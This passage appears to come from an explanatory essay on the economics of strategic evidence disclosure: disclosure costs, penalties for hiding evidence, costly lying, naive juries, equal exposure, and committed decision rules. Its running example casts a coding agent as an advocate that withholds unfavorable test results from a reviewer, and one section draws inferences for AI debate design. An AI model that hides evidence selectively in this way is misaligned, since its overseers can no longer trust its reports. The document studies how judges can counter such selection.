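Now suppose a critic will show the result of one test, which a sound module passes 80 percent of the time and a faulty one 40 percent. If the agent stays silent, a pass will raise the reviewer's belief from 40 to 57 percent, and a failure will lower it to 18 percent. The reviewer expects these changes to cancel out on average. But the agent thinks the module is probably sound, so it puts the chance of a pass at 64 percent and expects the reviewer to end up at 43 percent on average. Silence is now worth 0.43 to the agent instead of 0.40. If the agent shows its evidence, the reviewer will share its belief, so the agent expects the reviewer to average 60 percent after the critic's test. Disclosure therefore gains the agent only 0.17, which is less than it costs, so the agent stays silent.

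This illustrates a theorem from *Information Validates the Prior* (2021), by the same three economists. When two people disagree, each expects new evidence to move the other's belief toward their own on average, and expects more informative evidence to move it further. A better-informed critic therefore makes the agent disclose less. If the critic's evidence settled the question, the agent would expect the reviewer to reach 60 percent on average without its help, so it would not accept any cost to show its own evidence.

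A concealment cost reverses the disagreement. If hiding evidence costs the agent 0.2, an agent at the threshold might think the module has a 40 percent chance of being sound, while a reviewer who is shown no evidence puts the chance at 60 percent. The agent expects the critic's test to lower the reviewer's estimate to about 57 percent. With the test, hiding the evidence gains the agent only 0.17, which is less than the 0.2 cost, so it discloses.

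The same reasoning applies to the critic, which wants the reviewer's belief to fall. Under a disclosure cost, a critic at its threshold is more pessimistic about the module than the reviewer, so it expects the agent's evidence to lower the reviewer's belief on average. The agent and the critic therefore each expect the other's evidence to help their own side, even though they want opposite decisions. For this reason, Kartik and colleagues distinguish the effect from free-riding, in which people leave the work toward a shared goal to others.

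They find that the effect holds even when the advocates speak in turn or the judge doesn't know which side each one favors. If the agent speaks first and disclosure has a cost, the agent discloses less when the critic who follows is better informed.

### When the judge is worse off with both advocates

Under a concealment cost, a second advocate always helps the judge, because it brings its own evidence and makes the first advocate show more. Under a disclosure cost, the second advocate still brings its own evidence but makes the first show less, so the judge can end up worse off.

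In Kartik and colleagues' example, the state is equally likely to be good or bad. Each advocate has an 80 percent chance of having evidence. The evidence reveals the state 30 percent of the time and otherwise puts the chance of a good state at 70 or 30 percent. Showing it costs 0.36. The judge estimates the probability that the state is good and loses the square of the difference between that estimate and the truth (1 for good, 0 for bad).

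In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, an unopposed advocate that wants to raise the judge's belief shows both kinds of favorable evidence. Showing the 70 percent evidence nets 0.34, while silence leaves the judge's belief at about 0.31, so showing it is just worth the cost. When an opposed advocate joins, an advocate with the 70 percent evidence expects to earn 0.3414 from silence, even under the assumptions most favorable to disclosure, so showing it is no longer worth the cost. Both advocates therefore show only favorable evidence that settles the question.

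| What the judge sees | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.2500 |
| One advocate's disclosures, at a cost of 0.36 | 0.1864 |
| Two opposed advocates' disclosures, at a cost of 0.36 | 0.1900 |
| Two opposed advocates' disclosures, at a cost of 0.38 (one equilibrium) | 0.1864 |
| All the evidence both advocates hold | 0.1138 |

Adding the second advocate raises the error by only about 2 percent. But the two advocates together hold enough evidence to cut the error to 0.1138, and the judge misses most of that benefit. The fourth row shows that a higher cost can help. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which one advocate stops showing evidence and the other goes back to showing both kinds of favorable evidence.

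With other numbers, the same result holds for two advocates on the same side. Kartik and colleagues conclude that Shin's case for adversarial procedures needs qualifying, because disclosure costs are large in litigation. Their finding also limits Milgrom and Roberts's more hopeful view of competition between advocates.

The general result assumes that the advocates' evidence is independent and that an advocate gains in proportion to the judge's belief. When both draw on the same evidence, opposed advocates may disclose less than they would alone even if messages are free, as in the earlier example in which each had a 1/2 chance of receiving the grade. When gains are not proportional to the judge's belief, the effect of adding a second advocate under a cost can be weaker or even reversed. This seriously limits the result for a judge who can only approve or reject, because an advocate then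 cares only about whether the judge's belief crosses a threshold.

### Random checks and penalties

A judge who can have agents inspected and punished for hiding evidence can turn a disclosure cost into a concealment cost. In January 2015, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In the running example, the signing server keeps its own records, so an inspector who checks them can always tell whether a silent agent had a grade.

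Suppose that after the reviewer's decision, the inspector checks each silent agent with probability q and imposes a penalty F if it hid a grade. Showing a grade costs d, and silence is worth s. An agent with grade x gets x − d by showing it and s − qF on average by hiding it, so it shows the grade when

x ≥ s + d − qF.

The net cost of disclosure is d − qF. If the expected penalty for hiding, qF, is greater than d, hiding costs more than disclosing, and by Kartik and colleagues' result a second advocate then always helps the judge. In their example d is 0.36, so with a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty for each advocate would have to be above 3.6 to meet this condition. An advocate gains only 1 from moving the judge from certainty that the state is bad to certainty that it is good.

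Getting every grade disclosed may take a much larger penalty. If the reviewer is sure that the agent has a grade, it is enough that qF ≥ d, because unraveling does the rest. With d at 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of detection, a penalty of 1 is enough. If the agent may have no grade, the penalty must also outweigh what the agent could gain by pretending to have none. When every agent with a grade shows it, silence is innocent and worth the average grade, 1/2. An agent with a grade of 0 then discloses only if −d ≥ 1/2 − qF, so the condition is

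qF ≥ average grade − worst grade + d = 1/2 + d.

The penalty must now be at least 6 if the chance of detection is 10 percent, and at least 60 if it is 1 percent. If the agent can't lose more than 2, the inspector must check at least 30 percent of silent agents. The condition is the same whether the agent has a 50 or 99 percent chance of having a grade, because once everyone else with a grade discloses it, the only other silent agents are those without one.

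Smaller penalties still get agents to show some grades they would otherwise hide. If the agent has an even chance of having a grade and showing it is free, an expected penalty (qF) of 0.2 lowers the threshold for showing it from 0.41 to 0.23. Punishing silent agents that had no grade would not lower the threshold further, since they have nothing to disclose.

The form of the penalty also matters. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies damages proportional to the amount a buyer overpaid. In a simple version, showing a grade is free, and an agent who hides a grade of x is rated s. With probability q the agent is caught and pays m times the overrating, s − x. Hiding then earns s − qm(s − x) on average, which is more than x for any grade below s unless qm is at least 1. With a 10 percent chance of detection, agents with grades below s would still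 hide them if damages were five times the overrating. The multiple would have to reach ten to deter them.

Checks without a penalty can backfire. Suppose again that the agent always has a grade and pays 0.1 to show it. Before deciding, the reviewer inspects half of the silent agents and learns their grades, but punishes nobody. A silent agent now has an even chance of having its grade revealed for free, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure. The threshold t now solves

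t − 0.1 = t/2 + t/4,

where the right side averages the agent's own grade, if the reviewer inspects, with the value of uninspected silence, t/2. The threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The reviewer still misses a fifth of all grades, but these now range from 0 to 0.4 instead of 0 to 0.2, and the average squared error is four times as large. Kartik and colleagues make the general point that when an advocate pays to disclose, the judge may be better off giving up free access to a limited amount of other information.

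### Lies at a price

If an advocate can fake evidence at a cost, the judge can no longer take a report as proof. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies two opposed advocates who both know the truth. Each reports a number to a judge, who must choose between two options. A truthful report costs the advocate nothing, and a false one costs more the further it is from the truth.

Suppose a module's merit can be any number, and the reviewer should approve it if its merit is zero or more. Positive and negative merits of the same size are equally likely. The agent wants approval and the critic wants rejection. Each gains 1 from winning and loses the distance between its report and the truth. In the equilibrium that Vaccari considers most reasonable, the reviewer acts on the average of the two reports when they point to different decisions.

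If the merit is more than 1/2, both advocates tell the truth. The agent would never understate the merit, so the critic could win only by reporting a number below −1/2. Such a lie would cost more than 1, which is more than winning is worth. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, both advocates also tell the truth when the merit is below −1/2.

Between these limits, neither advocate can settle on a single report. If the merit is 1/4 and the agent tells the truth, the critic can win by reporting slightly less than −1/4. The agent can prevent this by exaggerating so much that the critic would no longer gain from a lie large enough to win. But the critic would then tell the truth, and the agent would have exaggerated needlessly. In equilibrium, each advocate tells the truth half the time. The other half, the agent reports a number chosen uniformly at random between 1/4 and 3/4, and the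 critic does the same between −3/4 and −1/4.

The reviewer learns the exact merit whenever the critic admits that the merit is positive, which happens half the time. A lying critic always beats a truthful agent and beats a lying one half the time, so the reviewer wrongly rejects the module in 37.5 percent of cases. For a merit θ between −1/2 and 1/2, the chance of a wrong decision is (1 − 4θ²)/2. This chance rises to one half as the merit approaches zero, where a mistake would do the least harm in many real decisions.

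If all merits between −1/2 and 1/2 are equally likely, the reviewer decides wrongly in a third of these cases. A lone agent could raise this to half. In the equilibrium that is best for the agent, it reports 1/2 for every module in this range and the reviewer approves them all. Adding an opponent therefore removes a third of the errors, far fewer than it would if neither side could fake evidence.

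Raising the cost of lying narrows the range of merits over which advocates lie. If a false report costs k times its distance from the truth, both advocates tell the truth whenever the merit is more than 1/(2k) from zero. Doubling k halves the range in which lies occur, but within that range the reviewer still errs in a third of cases. Vaccari finds that if each further step from the truth costs more than the last, large lies are more common than small ones. In equilibrium, the chance that an advocate tells a lie of a given size depends on what it would cost the opponent to outdo that lie.

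There are also equilibria in which the reviewer always decides correctly. In one, the reviewer approves a module only if the agent reports a merit of at least 1. An agent whose module has negative merit would lose more by faking that report than it would gain from approval. An agent whose module has a merit between 0 and 1 reports exactly 1, and the critic always tells the truth.

Vaccari considers this equilibrium fragile. Suppose the merit is 1/4 and the agent saves money by reporting 1/4, as the critic does. The reviewer would have to reject a module that both advocates call good, on the belief that both had departed from their usual strategies and that the critic had paid to lie against its own interest. The simpler explanation is that only the agent had departed. A reviewer who reasons this way approves the module, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate. Vaccari proves that every equilibrium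 with perfect decisions fails this test.

These errors depend on the reviewer having only two choices. In a model by Emons and Fluet (2009), the judge can adjust the decision by degree. This model has a more robust equilibrium in which the two sides exaggerate by predictable amounts, so the judge can subtract the exaggeration to recover the truth.

Free silence can also make perfect decisions more robust. In an April 2023 preprint of the same paper, Vaccari also lets the advocates say nothing. If silence is free for at least one of them, there is an equilibrium in which that advocate stays silent, the judge relies on the other, and every decision is correct. An unexpected report no longer exposes the advocate who made it, because the judge has no truthful second report to compare it with. If silence costs both advocates even a small amount, no equilibrium with perfect decisions passes the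 test. So a penalty for silence, which helps when evidence can't be faked, may do harm when advocates can lie at a cost.

With three or more informed advocates, everyone telling the truth can be an equilibrium, because a single liar would stand out. But Vaccari shows that this equilibrium breaks down if the advocates can talk beforehand, since those who want the same decision can gain by agreeing to tell the same lie.

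## Judges who take the disclosed evidence at face value

Every rule so far requires the judge to understand something about the advocates or the evidence. Even the accept-unless-refuted rule works only if the judge knows what evidence could exist in each state. An averaging judge, who takes the disclosed items at face value, lacks such knowledge or doesn't use it.

Some judges have to take the disclosed evidence at face value. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, point out that when a party relies on the privilege against self-incrimination, the court must not infer anything from the missing evidence. A court that wanted to correct for selection would also lack most of the information it needs, because it can't see how long each side searched or why it stopped.

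### A lone advocate and an averaging judge

Suppose the server has signed ten measurements of the payment module's quality, with the values 1 through 10. Their average is 5.5. The reviewer starts from a benchmark of 5, which counts as much as one measurement, and averages it with whatever the coding agent forwards. The agent forwards the 10, which brings the estimate to 7.5, and then the 9, which brings it to 8. Adding the 8 would change nothing and any lower value would reduce the estimate, so the reviewer ends up at 8.

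An item raises an average only if it is above that average, so the agent's disclosure threshold equals the reviewer's resulting estimate. More evidence makes the error worse. If the server had signed a hundred measurements, ten of each value, the agent would forward only the ten 10s, and the reviewer's estimate would be about 9.5. As the record grows, the estimate approaches the best value a measurement can take, however poor the module is.

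### Litigants who pay for their evidence

Milgrom and Roberts showed that an opponent who can prove the exact grade protects even a naive reviewer. Most litigants can't prove that much. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) studied litigants who have only statistical evidence, have to pay for it, and show the jury a selection. They found that the jury still reaches the full-information decision, provided both litigants choose to produce evidence.

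Botelho (2001) sets out their model in *Strategic behavior at trial*. The defendant's share of liability is a number p, which both litigants know and the jury doesn't. Each litigant gathers evidence by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p, and pays a fixed price per toss. Heads favor the plaintiff and tails favor the defendant. The jury treats the tosses it sees as a random sample. It is also biased, as if it had seen some heads and tails before the trial.

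A simplified version shows why the jury gets the right answer. Let H and T be the heads and tails that the jury counts, including the imaginary ones, so that its estimate is H ÷ (H + T). One more head raises the estimate by about T ÷ (H + T)², and one more tail lowers it by about H ÷ (H + T)². The plaintiff needs 1/p tosses on average to get a head, and the defendant needs 1/(1 − p) to get a tail. Each side continues until another favorable toss would cost more than it gains. If both pay the same price per toss and have the same amount at stake, this gives

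T ÷ H = (1/p) ÷ (1/(1 − p)) = (1 − p) ÷ p,

and the jury's estimate H ÷ (H + T) is exactly p. The jury doesn't allow for selection, but favorable evidence costs more to find when it is rare, so the side with the weaker case shows less of it.

Suppose p is 0.2, and the difference between no liability and full liability is worth the price of 250 tosses to each side. The litigants then stop when the jury counts 8 heads and 32 tails. If the jury started with 2 imaginary heads and 2 imaginary tails, the plaintiff adds 6 heads and the defendant 30 tails. If it started with 6 heads and 2 tails, the plaintiff adds only 2 heads. The jury's estimate is 20 percent in both cases, so its initial bias saves the plaintiff money but doesn't change the verdict.

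### What the naive jury's success depends on

The result fails if the jury's bias is strong enough. If the jury starts with 12 heads and 2 tails, the plaintiff does best to show nothing and rely on the bias. The defendant stops after about 35 tails, and the jury's estimate ends at 24 percent. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, add that strong bias affects which disputes reach court by lowering the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and defendants fight.

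The two sides must also have equal costs and stakes. The estimate falls from 20 to 11 percent if the defendant pays half as much per toss as the plaintiff, or has twice as much at stake. Daughety and Reinganum think unequal stakes are normal when a court decides liability first and damages later. At the liability stage, the defendant stands to lose the award plus the costs of the second stage, while the plaintiff stands to gain the award minus those costs, so the defendant searches harder.

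The kind of bias also matters. Imaginary heads and tails add a fixed amount to the count, which the other side can offset. A jury that counted every real head twice would arrive at 33 percent instead of 20, because the number of extra heads grows with the evidence. Farmer and Pecorino study this multiplying kind of bias and find that it generally affects the outcome.

Botelho lets the court choose whose evidence to rely on, and her numerical examples are much less encouraging. Whether the true share of defective products is 20, 50 or 80 percent, the court's final estimate depends only on its initial belief. The estimate is 17 percent if the court expected 20, 50 if it expected 50, and 83 if it expected 80. Each side in these examples can sample at most two items, so neither has much chance of overturning a firm belief.

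Another condition concerns how the court combines the evidence. Daughety and Reinganum study a court that sets damages halfway between the estimates most favorable to the plaintiff and to the defendant. Each side pays experts one at a time until it gets an estimate it is willing to present. Suppose the true harm is 50 and experts' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If both sides pay the same per expert, the award averages 50. If an expert costs the plaintiff 4 and the defendant 1, the plaintiff stops at the first estimate above 60, the defendant stops at the first one below 20, and the award averages 45.

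Even equal costs don't make the award accurate if the estimates are skewed. Suppose the true harm is 100, most estimates are below that, and a few are far above it (an exponential distribution). Under Daughety and Reinganum's formula, the award averages about 250 if each expert costs 1, and about 91 if each costs 40. When experts are cheap, the plaintiff keeps looking until it finds a rare, huge estimate, and the court gives that estimate the same weight as the defendant's ordinary one. By contrast, Froeb and Kobayashi's jury counts every item, so a side that has found only a few favorable items has little influence.

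### Equal exposure and equal speech

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gets a similar result without making evidence costly. In the model, the evidence already exists, each advocate controls its own set of items, and an institution decides in advance how much weight each item will carry if its owner shows it. The institution can't force anyone to disclose. An advocate who withholds an item loses that item's weight and can't transfer it to a better item.

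Suppose the agent and the critic each hold 100 measurements of the module, of which 20 are 9s and 80 are 4s, so the true average is 5. The agent shows its 20 nines and the critic shows its 80 fours. The reviewer weights these 100 items equally and gets an average of 5, although each side has hidden the measurements that hurt its case.

Now suppose each side has half the total weight and can put all of it on the items it chooses to show. The agent's half goes to 9s and the critic's half to 4s, so the reviewer arrives at 6.5. A moderator who made both sides show the same number of items would also get 6.5. Cao and Sun therefore distinguish exposure, their term for the opportunity to speak, from the amount each side says. Equal exposure gives the right answer here because it lets the critic say four times as much as the agent.

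This works because deviations above and below the mean cancel out. A fifth of the measurements are 4 points above the mean and four fifths are 1 point below it, so the agent's upward pull (0.2 × 4) equals the critic's downward pull (0.8 × 1). The same holds for any distribution, however lopsided, if both sides draw on the same kind of evidence and that evidence is right on average.

When weight can move freely, the reviewer's estimate doesn't reflect how common each value is. The true average would be 6.5 if half of the measurements were 9s, and 4.25 if only a twentieth were. The reviewer would arrive at 6.5 in all these cases, because the estimate depends only on the most extreme values available and on how the institution divided the weight. Cao and Sun show that, in large samples, such a judge can do no better than one who ignores the evidence and always gives the same answer.

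Even a little movement causes some error. If a tenth of each side's unused weight passes to the items that side shows, the estimate in the example rises from 5 to 5.27. The institution could correct this by giving the agent 42 percent of the total weight instead of half. But a module with equal numbers of 9s and 4s would still need an even split, and the institution has to set the division before it knows which kind of module it has.

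### One cutoff for both sides

In Cao and Sun's model, the agent shows the evidence that lies above the judge's eventual decision, and the critic shows the evidence that lies below it. Suppose each holds ten measurements with the values 1 to 10, and the reviewer's benchmark of 5 again counts as much as one measurement. The agent shows 6 to 10, the critic shows 1 to 5, and the reviewer's estimate is 5.45. Full disclosure by both would give 5.48, while the agent alone brought the reviewer to 8.

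To find the cutoff c in general, set the upward and downward pulls equal:

benchmark weight × (benchmark − c) + Σ weight × (value − c) = Σ weight × (c − value),

where the first sum covers the agent's items above c and the second covers the critic's items below c. As c rises, the left side falls and the right side doesn't, so they can be equal at only one point. Cao and Sun prove that every equilibrium leads to this decision, for any finite set of items. Limiting the judge to approving or rejecting doesn't change which option wins, because the agent can always keep the average from falling below c and the critic can always keep it from rising above c.

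The analysis first assumes that each advocate knows what evidence the other holds. It then shows that, with large samples and equally weighted items, the result is nearly the same when advocates see only their own evidence.

Changing how the weight is divided moves the cutoff. Suppose each side has a large set of measurements spread evenly between 0 and 10, with a true average of 5.

| Agent's share of the weight | Reviewer's estimate | Share of its items the agent shows | Share of its items the critic shows |
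| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 6.7 | 33% | 67% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 9% | 91% |

An advocate with more exposure becomes more selective about what it discloses, while its opponent discloses more. If both sides hold the same number of items, someone who counted only the disclosed items in the second row would think the critic had the advantage. In the last row, a critic with only 1 percent of the weight still keeps the estimate from approaching 10.

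### When the two sides hold different kinds of evidence

Equal exposure is no longer right if one side's evidence is more spread out than the other's. Let G be the average amount by which the agent's items exceed the true value, counting items below it as zero. Let L be the average amount by which the critic's items fall short of it, counting items above it as zero. Cao and Sun show that in large samples, the agent's share r leads to the true value only if

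r × G = (1 − r) × L.

The side with the larger favorable deviations must therefore get less than half of the exposure. Suppose the true quality is 4, the agent's measurements are spread evenly within 2.25 of it, and the critic's are spread evenly within 1. The agent should then get about 31 percent of the exposure. If both sides got equal exposure, the judge would estimate 4.3 instead of 4.

The right share may depend on the truth the judge is trying to find. In Cao and Sun's example, the quality is either 4 or 6. If it is 4, the agent's measurements are more spread out than the critic's, so the agent should get 31 percent. If it is 6, the critic's are more spread out, so the agent should get 69 percent. If the institution thinks 6 has an 80 percent chance, the best single share for the agent is 61 percent. The reviewer then estimates 4.48 when the quality is 4 and 5.87 when it is 6. The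 expected squared error is about a third lower than with equal shares, but both estimates are still wrong.

A single division works for every state only if the ratio of G to L is always the same. The institution can meet this condition without knowing the state, but it must know how the two bodies of evidence compare. Each side's evidence must also average out to the truth before selection. If all the critic's measurements came from a faulty instrument, no choice of weights would reliably correct the estimate.

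### Lost precision

An estimate that is right on average still varies more than it would under full disclosure. If the agent happens to have drawn unusually few 9s, the reviewer sees fewer 9s but not the extra 4s the agent drew instead. When both sides have the same kind of evidence, equal exposure and samples of similar size, Cao and Sun find that selection adds the variance of |X − θ| to the variance of each measurement X, where θ is the true value. For evidence spread evenly over a range, this raises the variance by 25 percent, as much as losing a fifth of the measurements would. In the example with 9s and 4s, the increase is 36 percent.

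This extra error shrinks as the samples grow, unlike the error that a lone advocate causes.

### Equal word limits in a debate

Cao and Sun don't study AI debate, so any implication for it is an inference from their model. Researchers might give two debaters equal word limits to be fair. But a word limit is more like weight that can move freely between items than weight attached to particular ones, because a debater who leaves out a weak point can use the words on a stronger one.

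Suppose each of the two debaters has the measurements from the earlier example, 20 nines and 80 fours, and can show a certain number of them within the word limit.

| Most items each side can show | Items shown | Judge's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 or fewer | Equal numbers of 9s and 4s | 6.5 |
| 40 | 20 nines, 40 fours | 5.67 |
| 60 | 20 nines, 60 fours | 5.25 |
| 80 or more | 20 nines, 80 fours | 5 |

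The numbers would be the same if the debaters shared one set of 100 measurements, as they do when both quote from the same document. A tight limit favors whichever side has the rarer and more extreme evidence. A loose limit brings the estimate back to 5, because that side runs out of good items while its opponent continues. But even a loose limit gives that side too much influence if it can fill its remaining words by repeating or elaborating on its best items in ways that impress the judge.

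The model therefore implies that an averaging judge would do better if each passage or test result had its own slot, left empty when the debater omits that item. It is uncertain how much this would help a real judge, because most of a debate consists of arguments, which have no obvious numerical value, and a judge who reads them doesn't simply take an average.

### The list of evidence

The main objection to this result is that someone must fix the list of evidence in advance. Cao and Sun illustrate their model with a panel that registers a set of studies, their owners and their prominence before anyone knows the results. For each entry, the panel accepts only the authenticated result of that study, and only once. It must refuse substitutes, late additions, and attempts to present one result as several. Cao and Sun acknowledge that these requirements are substantial and that relaxing them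 would change the game.

Suppose the agent can take 500 measurements in private and then choose which 100 to enter. About 100 of them will be nines, and the agent will enter only those. The critic still shows its 80 fours, so the reviewer arrives at 6.8, which is worse than under equal speech. A debater that searches a long document for quotations is in much the same position, because nobody has listed the possible quotations beforehand.

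A judge who knows the list may not need equal exposure either. In the example, the reviewer could see that 80 of the agent's slots and 20 of the critic's are empty, infer that the agent is hiding 4s and the critic is hiding 9s, and reconstruct the whole record. Equal exposure is mainly useful for judges who can't make this inference or aren't allowed to.

A judge who makes only half of the inference can do worse than one who makes none. If the reviewer counts the agent's empty slots as 4s but takes the critic's evidence at face value, the estimate falls from 5 to about 4.6. This matters because people in laboratory experiments tend to correct for selection, but not enough.

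## Fixing the rule of judgment in advance

In Cao and Sun's model, an institution fixes the weight of each item before anyone discloses anything. A judge who can commit could go further and bind themselves to a complete decision rule, which lists what they will decide after anything an advocate might show, including nothing. The designers of an AI debate do something similar when they fix the training reward. In many disclosure games, commitment gets the judge no better result than they could get without it, even though it lets them promise to reward unwelcome evidence or threaten to punish silence more harshly than the facts justify.

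### The dean's three salaries

*Evidence Games: Truth and Commitment* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) uses the example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean. The dean wants the salary to match the professor's value, and the professor wants as much money as possible. Half the time, the professor has no evidence and an expected value of 60. A quarter of the time, they have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and a value of 90. The remaining quarter of the time, they have bad evidence, such as a rejected paper, and a value of 30. The professor can hide evidence but can't prove that they have none.

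If the dean decides after hearing from the professor, a professor with good evidence shows it and gets 90, and one with a rejection hides it. Two thirds of silent professors then have no evidence and one third are hiding a rejection, so the dean pays each silent professor 50. This is the same threshold as Dye's, with three possible cases instead of a continuous range.

Now suppose the dean announces a salary for each case beforehand. The dean should pay 90 for good evidence, so only the other two salaries are left to choose. The table compares a few rules by the average squared difference between salary and value.

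| Salary for silence | Salary for bad evidence | A professor with bad evidence | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | hides it | 150 |
| 60 | 30 | hides it | 225 |
| 45 | 55 | shows it | 269 |
| 0 | 30 | shows it | 1,800 |

To get professors to admit to a rejection, the dean must pay at least as much for bad evidence as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so if the dean pays more for bad evidence, lowering that salary or raising the one for silence always reduces the error until the two are equal. The best equal salary is 50, which is what silent professors get when the dean announces no rule in advance. Threatening to pay nothing for silence makes every professor with a rejection reveal it, but it is by far the worst rule in the table because half of all professors have no evidence to show.

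Hart and colleagues apply this to defendants who refuse to answer questions. A court that may not hold silence against a defendant resembles a dean who pays 60 for it, as in the second row. They conclude that the law should allow adverse inferences from silence. English law has moved partway in this direction since 1994, and suspects are now warned that it may harm their defense if they fail to mention something they later rely on in court. The table treats all errors alike, but many people think it is worse to punish the innocent than to acquit the guilty. A court that shared this view would value silence somewhere between 50 and 60, whether or not it announced its rule in advance.

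### Why an announced rule adds nothing

The general theorem covers what Hart and colleagues call evidence games. It has these conditions:

- The advocate wants the highest possible reward, whatever evidence it holds.
- For any belief about the advocate, the judge has one ideal reward and does steadily worse as the actual reward moves away from it in either direction. The judge's payoff must also change smoothly with the reward.
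- The advocate can show all of its evidence.
- If an advocate with evidence A can pass for one with B, and an advocate with B can pass for one with C, then the advocate with A can also pass for the one with C.
- The equilibrium is truth-leaning, which means that telling the whole truth has a vanishingly small advantage.

Under these conditions, any given advocate gets the same reward in every truth-leaning equilibrium and under the best announced rule. Evidence may still stay hidden in such an equilibrium, but the theorem implies that the judge would not gain from a rule that brought it out.

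The reasoning follows the salary example. Suppose that in equilibrium one advocate withholds evidence to pass for another that has less evidence. The imitator must be worth less than the advocate it imitates, or it would have no reason to pretend. It can also show everything the other can, so no rule can give it a smaller reward. A rule could therefore separate the two only by giving the larger reward to the one that deserves less, and the judge does better by rewarding them equally.

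Hart and colleagues define truth-leaning by making two small changes to the game and letting them shrink to zero. The advocate gets a tiny bonus for showing all its evidence, and there is a tiny chance that it shows everything regardless of its interests, perhaps by mistake. As a result, an advocate that would do equally well by showing all or part of its evidence shows all of it, and a judge who receives a report that nobody was expected to send assumes it contains all the advocate's evidence.

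The second consequence conflicts with skeptical inference, as a variant of the salary example shows. Suppose 20 percent of professors have good evidence, an acceptance, and are worth 102. Another 5 percent have both an acceptance and a rejection, and are worth 42. In one equilibrium, both groups show only the acceptance and get 90, their average value, while everyone else gets 50. In another, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. Nobody gains by showing an acceptance in this second equilibrium, because the dean would suspect them of hiding a rejection too. The dean's average squared error is 294 in the first equilibrium and 594 in the second.

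Truth-leaning rules out the silent equilibrium, because a dean who took an unexpected acceptance at face value would pay 102 for it. A dean who can commit could also avoid this equilibrium by announcing the salaries of 90 and 50 in advance. Once the professors believe the announcement, the dean has no reason to break it, so commitment is needed only to coordinate expectations.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) applies truth-leaning to evidence with no upper limit. For example, a hedge fund manager shows investors a record of weekly returns but can hide when the record began, and so can cut off any number of early weeks. In equilibrium, managers still show some early losses, and investors don't mark them down for it. If all managers with poor records showed nothing, investors would think so little of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more losses than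 gains would do better to show everything.

### A justification without a taste for truth

A judge might not want to assume that advocates prefer the truth even slightly. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, derive the same outcomes in evidence games from the advocates' self-interest. They reject an equilibrium if some group of advocates could announce a joint change of strategy that only they are able and willing to join, and that would benefit all of them if the judge understood who had joined. In the silent equilibrium, all the professors with an acceptance could announce that they will show it. The dean would then pay all of them, including those who also have a rejection, 90 instead of 60.

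Gieczewski and Titova prove that in evidence games, every truth-leaning outcome passes this test. In other disclosure games, the test can rule out the equilibria that are best for the judge. In one of their examples, a centrist incumbent knows whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would be better for voters, but cares only about being re-elected. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent. If the incumbent says nothing and the voter learns nothing from the silence, the voter takes the sure 0.9 and re-elects the incumbent.

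The voter could instead treat silence as strong evidence for, for example, the right-wing challenger. The incumbent would then lose whether or not they stayed silent, so they might as well reveal the truth. But an incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases, so the test rejects this reading as arbitrary, and silence is the only equilibrium left.

Commitment would help here. A voter who could promise never to re-elect a silent incumbent would remove the incumbent's incentive to stay silent, and would get 1 instead of 0.9 if the incumbent then revealed the truth. The theorem about evidence games doesn't apply, because the voter wants to re-elect the incumbent when unsure of the answer but never when certain of it.

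### An advocate who doesn't want too much

Commitment also helps if what the advocate wants depends on its evidence. In another version of the salary example, half of the professors have a value of 60 and no evidence, and want as high a salary as possible. The other half have a value of 30 and bad evidence, but want a salary as close to 50 as possible, perhaps because a higher one would bring extra duties.

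A dean who can't commit to salaries in advance can't separate the two groups. If the groups did separate, the dean would pay 60 for silence and 30 for bad evidence, so a professor with bad evidence would prefer to stay silent and get 60. Everyone therefore stays silent and gets 45, which is 15 away from the right salary in every case.

Suppose the dean instead commits to paying 75 for silence and 30 for bad evidence. A professor with bad evidence prefers 30, which is 20 away from their ideal, to 75, which is 25 away. The dean then pays professors with bad evidence the correct salary, and is off by 15 only for the others. Committing to 65 and 35 is better still, because both salaries are off by only 5 and a professor with bad evidence is still just willing to show it.

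These rules work only if the dean is committed to them. Once the professors with bad evidence have revealed it, the dean knows that a silent professor is worth 60 and would rather pay that than 75 or 65. If the professors expected the dean to pay 60, those with bad evidence would go back to hiding it.

### A reviewer with time for one check

The theorem about evidence games assumes that the reward can vary by degree, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who can only approve or reject. The earlier ten-test example had an equilibrium in which agents proved only that at least six tests had passed, and modules with exactly six passes were approved. The reviewer could prevent this by announcing that they will approve only modules with proof of seven passes. This needs no real commitment either, because agents with seven or more passes would prove that they had at least seven, and the reviewer would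 then want to reject everyone else.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, find that this is true more generally for a judge who must accept or reject and can check only one of two facts. Suppose the payment module has independent scores for security and speed, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It deserves approval if the scores add up to at least 1. The agent knows both scores and can claim anything, but the reviewer has time to verify only one.

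A reviewer who ignores the agent can verify the security score and approve the module if it is at least 1/2, but this decision is wrong a quarter of the time. The best rule is to let the agent choose which score to verify and approve the module if that score is at least 2/3, which lowers the error rate to a sixth. The bar has to be higher than 1/2 because the agent will choose a score that clears the bar if either one does. The reviewer would follow this rule even without committing to it, since four fifths of the modules that clear the bar deserve approval and only an eighth of the others do.

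To show that no rule does better, Glazer and Rubinstein use what they call the L-principle. Suppose each score is simply good or bad, and only a module with two good scores deserves approval. A module that is only secure can make the same claims as the good one and pass if the reviewer checks security, and a module that is only fast can do the same if the reviewer checks speed. So under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision for these three modules add up to at least 1. The original example contains many such groups of three that don't overlap, so its error rate must be at least a sixth.

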